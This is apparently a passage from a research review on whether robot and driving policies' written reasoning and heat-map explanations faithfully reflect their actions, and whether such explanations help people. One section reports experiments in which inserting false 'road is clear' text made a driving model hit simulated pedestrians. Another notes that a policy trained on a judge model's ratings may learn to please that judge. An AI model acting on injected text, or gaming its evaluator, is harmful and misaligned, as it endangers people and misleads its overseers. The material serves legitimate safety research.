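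### Does changing the words change the movement?

Researchers can test a robot's stated reasons by keeping the images the same and replacing the text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated cars. The driving model ORION looked trustworthy at first, because its stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched what it did on 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the situation.

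They then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step on an empty road. On average, this shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.437 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and replacing them with the repeated word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION therefore reacted to the text but not to its meaning.

Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, showed the opposite pattern. Its words and actions often disagreed, but the meaning of its text affected its driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. They also placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the centre in three of four, though it had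 always stopped without the false text. Even with the false text, it stopped for a car blocking its lane. These effects are probably exaggerated, because the simulator's images look different from the real ones the model was trained on.

Manalu and colleagues found a similar contrast using recordings of real driving. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from the effect of each edit to allow for sensitivity to wording. For ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, removing the text or replacing it with dots moved the planned path more than changing the stated decision did. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. They consider this effect weak because blanking the cameras had about five times the effect. That is a demanding comparison, though, and a two-metre shift can matter a great deal on a road.

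The planned path ended on the side stated in the text in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA but only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5. This comparison is less convincing because Alpamayo 1.5's text describes small adjustments, such as "nudge left", and the path would still end on the right if the road bends right. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both its text and its path.

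*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that removing the text left the path nearly unchanged in two driving models, and calls their reasoning "functionally decorative".

### One robot arm, two conclusions

DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a robot arm, writes a short text before every ten movements. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced this text in 100 simulated runs. The arm succeeded in 86% of runs with its own text, 89% with a corrected one, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none, and none of these differences was statistically significant. In a larger set of runs, when the text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases where it barely moved may be harmless, since the policy can write "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still moving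 toward it.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same policy. They replaced the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They used ten tasks that share one scene, where only language determines which task to do.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
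| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Wrong objects | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the arm was given the wrong instruction, restoring the correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Its actions must therefore have depended on the words in that reasoning.

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the goal, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. The average loss over all four sets was about 8 points. That is still outside Karnik and colleagues' confidence interval for changed object names, which ran from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. The type of edit probably mattered too, since Trinh and colleagues mostly inserted objects that weren't in the scene. The results suggest that DeepThinkVLA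 uses its text to choose an object when nothing else settles the choice, but not to decide when to close its gripper.

### Making words and movements agree

Alpamayo 1.5 received extra reinforcement learning to make its movements match its text. An earlier version, Alpamayo R1, did not get this training, and inserted text affected it three to five times less. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training, but the newer version also has a stronger language model and learned from more data.

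In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) rewarded a driving policy for passing five consistency checks. These included whether its description fitted the image, whether its chosen manoeuvre followed from its reasons, and whether its path carried out the manoeuvre. Training for accurate paths alone produced texts that passed all five checks in 43.4% of cases. Adding the consistency reward raised this to 61.4%, while the average path error grew from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini both labelled the data behind the reward and judged the results, so the policy may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent.

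Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. The policy responded properly in both its words and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes. They acknowledge that agreement between words and path doesn't prove the words caused the movement, because a network could choose its path from the images and write text to match.

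Other training methods reward different things:

- *RoboAlign* (2026) rewards reasoning that leads to more accurate movements, which makes the text useful but not necessarily true.
- *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) generates several movements for each text and rewards those whose motion and predicted consequences fit it.
- *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) has a driving model write down its intended manoeuvres, reason about where they would lead, and correct them before it plans a path. It does this only in difficult scenes.

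Karnik and colleagues corrected the text without retraining the policy. A second model predicted whether an unfinished sentence would turn out correct and, if not, steered the choice of the next words. The share of correct texts from Alpamayo 1.5 rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult scenes, collisions fell from 46 to 32, although near misses rose from 15 to 18. The method also made DeepThinkVLA's texts more accurate, but the policy's success rate hardly changed (78.9% before, 78.3% after).

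### Why words can't cover every movement

Writing out its reasoning slows a robot down. OpenVLA generates 7 tokens, or pieces of output, for each movement, but 350 when it also writes its reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that a similar policy made 3 to 4 decisions per second without text and 0.3 to 0.5 with it on the same chip. A faster chip and optimised software raised the rate with text to at most 1.2 per second. A controller that issues a command every 20 milliseconds would issue about 50 in the time the policy took to write its reasoning once. Swift and Ace couldn't race or rally at that speed, so a written reason for their actions would have to come from a separate planner or a description written afterwards.

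Correcting the text takes even longer. Alpamayo 1.5 needed 2.27 seconds per decision with Karnik and colleagues' method, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 32 metres in that time.

Designers can save time by reusing text. Zawalski and colleagues kept the plan fixed for five steps, which made the arm 24% faster without reducing its success. Having a second copy of the policy update the plan in the background made it 40% faster but doubled the computing needed. A reused plan may be out of date, for example if somebody has moved the cup since it was written.

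Words therefore suit goals and plans that stay valid for several seconds, such as "move to the sponge". The explanation also has to be short enough for the operator to read in time.

### When is a stated reason useful?

Someone working beside a warehouse robot mostly needs to know where it will go next. The statement "Turning left at the next aisle" is useful if the robot nearly always turns left after saying it, even if the statement had no effect on the turn. It would meet only the first half of the Machinery Regulation's requirement for "what it is going to do and why". The robot's words and movement also have to agree in unusual situations, where the worker needs this most. If they agree only because both depend on the same images, they could easily stop agreeing in an unfamiliar scene.

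A text can also reveal a mistake before it causes harm. An operator who reads that the robot has labelled a hammer as a screwdriver can stop the robot without knowing exactly how the label affects its movement. But editing the text can correct the robot only if its policy acts on the text's meaning. The same dependence allowed a false sentence to make Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian. Designers could limit this danger by letting the text make a car brake but never cancel braking triggered by the camera images.

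Accident investigators should be especially sceptical of a system's written explanations. A car's log may contain "slowing down for the pedestrian" even though the car slowed for another reason. An investigator who has the network and the recorded images can rerun the network with a different sentence and check whether it still outputs a command to slow down.

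## How can an explanation be checked, and does it help people?

A heat map can convince people even when it misrepresents the network, so researchers need to run experiments on the policy to check whether an explanation is faithful. They also need experiments with people to find out whether it is useful, because even an accurate heat map may not help someone better decide when to stop the robot.

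### Deletion tests

A deletion test disturbs the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the policy's return falls. The fall means little by itself, because almost any disturbance makes a robot worse. Researchers compare it with the effect of disturbing the same number of random inputs:

$$D_k = J_k^{\text{random}} - J_k^{\text{top}},$$

where $J_k$ is the average return after replacing $k$ inputs. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues describe the same test for moments in a run. They also describe the reverse test, in which researchers disturb whatever the explanation ranks lowest and expect little to change.

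In an example with invented numbers, a robot arm receives 20 sensor readings and puts a part into its slot in 90% of runs. An attribution method ranks the readings, and an engineer replaces four of them in two ways.

| Replacement values | Success with the top four replaced | Success with a random four replaced | $D_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading's overall average | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
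| Readings from the same stage of another run, with linked readings changed together | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The ranking looks excellent when the engineer replaces readings with their averages, but this result could be misleading if the top four readings are joint angles. Their averages contradict the fingertip's position, which the engineer left unchanged. As with occlusion, the network receives an impossible input and may fail for that reason, even if it hardly uses the angles. The random picks don't correct for this, because they often include readings such as motor temperature, whose average is ordinary. The second replacement, which uses readings from a similar run, avoids impossible inputs and gives much weaker support for the ranking. It is also a gentler test, because the new reading may be close to the original.

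Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that the choice of what replaces the hidden pixels can reverse a test's result. They used an insertion test, which starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking should quickly restore the network's value estimate. In Pac-Man, heat maps made by covering patches of the screen in black scored 3.08 when the test started from a black screen, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When it started from random noise, the same heat maps scored 0.54 and the random ones 0.85. Heat maps made with grey patches did well when the test started from noise but about as badly as random maps when it started from black, so each set of maps had mostly measured the network's sensitivity to one kind of damage.

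Rankings of whole sensors may be less fragile. Kim and Park repeated their analysis of a simulated arm with four ways of replacing the camera images, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82. They also ran an insertion test, which keeps only the top-ranked inputs to check whether they are enough on their own, whereas the deletion test checks whether the robot can do without them. Their ranking scored 0.104 on insertion and a ranking made by replacing one input at a time scored 0.017, although the two had done almost equally well on deletion. The low insertion scores suggest that a few inputs were rarely enough for this arm.

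Different explanations can pass the same test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the location with the highest attribution score changed the network's choice in about half of all steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well on this measure but highlighted different kinds of information.

Some checks are too easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers sometimes measure faithfulness by whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values do by design. Some researchers now produce heat maps by optimising the insertion and deletion scores directly, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), so a high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it used to be. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion score, but to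 expose a gap in the test. Neither the insertion test nor the deletion test checks whether the network handles the disturbed input by the same internal computation as the original.

### Randomisation tests

An explanation of a network should change if somebody destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new heat map at each stage. Second, they trained a new network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images and compared its heat maps with the original network's.

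When the researchers randomised the network's layers, heat maps from plain gradients changed substantially, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped matching the original almost as soon as randomisation began, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture and might have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

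This result weakens the evidence from Kim and Choi's robot arms, because they used guided backpropagation as one of two methods to check their relevance scores. In 2020 Sixt and colleagues found that heat maps from several relevance-propagation rules, including z-plus, also hardly depended on a network's later layers. Kim and Choi's adapted rules may have the same weakness. An engineer could test this by randomising the arm's network and recalculating the scores, without moving the arm.

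Failing the test doesn't prove that a method is faulty, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When the pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

A heat map can depend on a network's weights, and so pass the randomisation test, but still mislead. When Huber and colleagues randomised the weights of Atari agents, most of the five methods they tested passed. The clearest exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method. Its maps changed relatively little when the output layer was randomised. Huber and colleagues think this is because the method counts changes in the outputs for all possible actions. Counting only changes in the chosen action's output largely fixed the problem.

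### Do the stories hold up?

When researchers use heat maps to say that certain pixels matter, they usually also describe what the agent is doing with them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used heat maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They used versions of two Atari games that allowed them to move objects or change the score while the game drew the screen as usual. This avoids the half-erased pictures that many deletion tests produce.

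In Breakout, heat maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at gaps. Researchers tested this interpretation by moving the brick pattern sideways. The highlighting weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when it moved right. An agent that aimed at gaps in general should have responded in much the same way wherever they were.

In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the heat maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed in every case, typically because it died early, so the score affected its play. Yet the highlighting of the score followed almost the same pattern as before, and changes in the highlighting correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.27 at most).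 The third claim was that the agent watched for enemies close to it. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly the heat maps highlighted them.

The heat map may have been right about the pixels despite the Breakout result. The network may have responded to that gap in that place, and people then read a general strategy into it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

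Roboticists can run such experiments by moving real objects. The robot's sensors then record a scene that can occur, but somebody has to set up every trial. Other explanations need different checks. For example, activation patching can test claims about a network's internal features, retraining can test claims about which sensors a robot needs, and a surrogate can be tested by measuring its agreement with the network.

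### What do people learn from explanations?

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people could match heat maps to the Pac-Man videos they came from. This shows the maps are readable, but a useful explanation should also help people judge or predict what an agent does.

Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students to compare two Breakout agents. One had learned to copy an expert's moves from hint pixels that the researchers had added at the top of the screen. The other had received random hints and had to rely on the game itself. The two looked nearly identical on video, and only 11 students (35.5%) judged the second agent's strategy more robust. After watching the same videos with heat maps, 18 (58.1%) did. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain could have come from watching the videos a second time. The first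 agent's reliance on hints was also unusually easy to see in a heat map, because the hint pixels were in one spot on the screen that had nothing to do with the game.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger experiment with 124 people who were not AI experts. Participants watched an agent in a small strategy game make 14 choices about what to attack. After each choice, one group saw heat maps, another saw bars showing the parts of the expected reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

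At the end, the group that had seen both the reward bars and the heat maps gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent made decisions than the group that had seen neither. Across all the groups, the bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of the heat maps could have been due to chance (p = 0.086). The bars also showed a fault in the agent's estimates, which included large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

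The explanations did not make people better at predicting the agent's choices. Participants guessed each target before they saw which one the agent chose, and no group improved during the session. For three of the 14 choices, the group with both explanations guessed worst and the group with neither guessed best. The people who saw both had more information than they could handle. All three groups that saw explanations took longer than the group that saw none, and the extra time for the group with both was more than the extra time for the two single-explanation groups combined.

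Policy summaries have helped people more with an easier task, telling which of two agents plays better. Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on 88 people in two experiments. Participants picked the better Pac-Man agent more often after watching clips of critical states than after watching randomly chosen clips. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, added heat maps to such clips and tested them on 133 people. Clips of critical states helped again, but in most cases the heat maps made no significant difference.

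In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, participants had to work out which rewards an agent preferred. Reward decomposition helped them in both Pac-Man and a driving simulation, while HIGHLIGHTS policy summaries helped only in Pac-Man. Showing both was no better overall than showing reward decomposition alone.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave 100 people the harder task of identifying a Pac-Man agent's goal from one moment of a game and an explanation. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

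| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% |
| A heat map | 22.5% |

The expected rewards mainly helped people identify one goal, losing a life. Only the agent trained for that goal had negative expected rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone. With heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. A robot's operator who sees a heat map will probably try to guess the robot's goal from it, even if heat maps aren't meant to show goals.

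*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that its explanations helped people predict which tasks a group of agents would do and whether a task would fail. However, the study compared them with explanations from another method, so it doesn't show how much better they are than no explanation.

### Confidence without better judgement

Towers and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, and most were overconfident. When they had seen a description of the next action, their more confident answers were less accurate. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how many answers they got right. Developers therefore can't tell whether an explanation works by asking users if it was clear.

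Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues studied people who judged reviews and answered reasoning questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People who saw explanations made no better decisions than those who saw the recommendations without them.

With a strong controller, this effect can look like an improvement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of a robot's plans are good and that an operator approves 70% of the good plans and 70% of the bad ones. The operator then makes the right decision 62% of the time. If an explanation raises both approval rates to 85%, the operator is right 71% of the time, but is no better at telling good plans from bad and now approves more of the bad ones. The better the controller is, the more often an operator who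 approves everything will be right, and the less we can learn about the explanation from an overall score.

A study can guard against this by reporting separately how often people approve bad plans. It can also give some participants explanations taken from a different run. If these help just as much, the benefit doesn't come from the content of the real explanations.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured trust and reliance in people who used an AI assistant that didn't control a robot. The more they trusted it, the more they over-relied on it, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78. When their trust was low, they tended to rely on it too little.

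In 2019, Edmonds and colleagues showed people recordings of a robot that had learned from demonstrations to open medicine bottles. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary did, but the explanations that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottles.

### Tests on physical robots

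The most informative tests on physical robots changed something and observed how the robot then moved. Remman and Lekkas placed boxes at the positions given by their counterfactuals, Grant and colleagues copied activations on an industrial arm, and Zawalski and colleagues let operators correct an arm's written reasoning. Kim and Choi calculated attribution scores for a physical Baxter robot but did not report a deletion test. Agrawal and colleagues ran their deletion tests on simulated arms, as did Kim and Park, who leave real robots to future work. The evidence for StateMask and policy summaries comes from games and simulators, and the user studies of reward decomposition used games and simulated driving.

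One likely reason is the number of runs needed. In the hypothetical deletion test above, an engineer who used average values would need only about 16 runs with each set of replaced readings to distinguish 30% success from 75%. With the more realistic values, which are less likely to mislead, distinguishing 70% from 80% would take about 290 runs with each set, or nearly ten hours in total at one minute per run. Both figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

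Most user studies of learned robot policies do not use a real robot. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which people learn to predict a robot's route in simplified taxi and skateboard tasks. *BXRL* calls it an open question whether explanations of behaviour improve people's decisions where safety is at stake. Researchers could test this on a robot arm by giving operators a stop button and counting how often they stop sound and faulty policies, with and without explanations.
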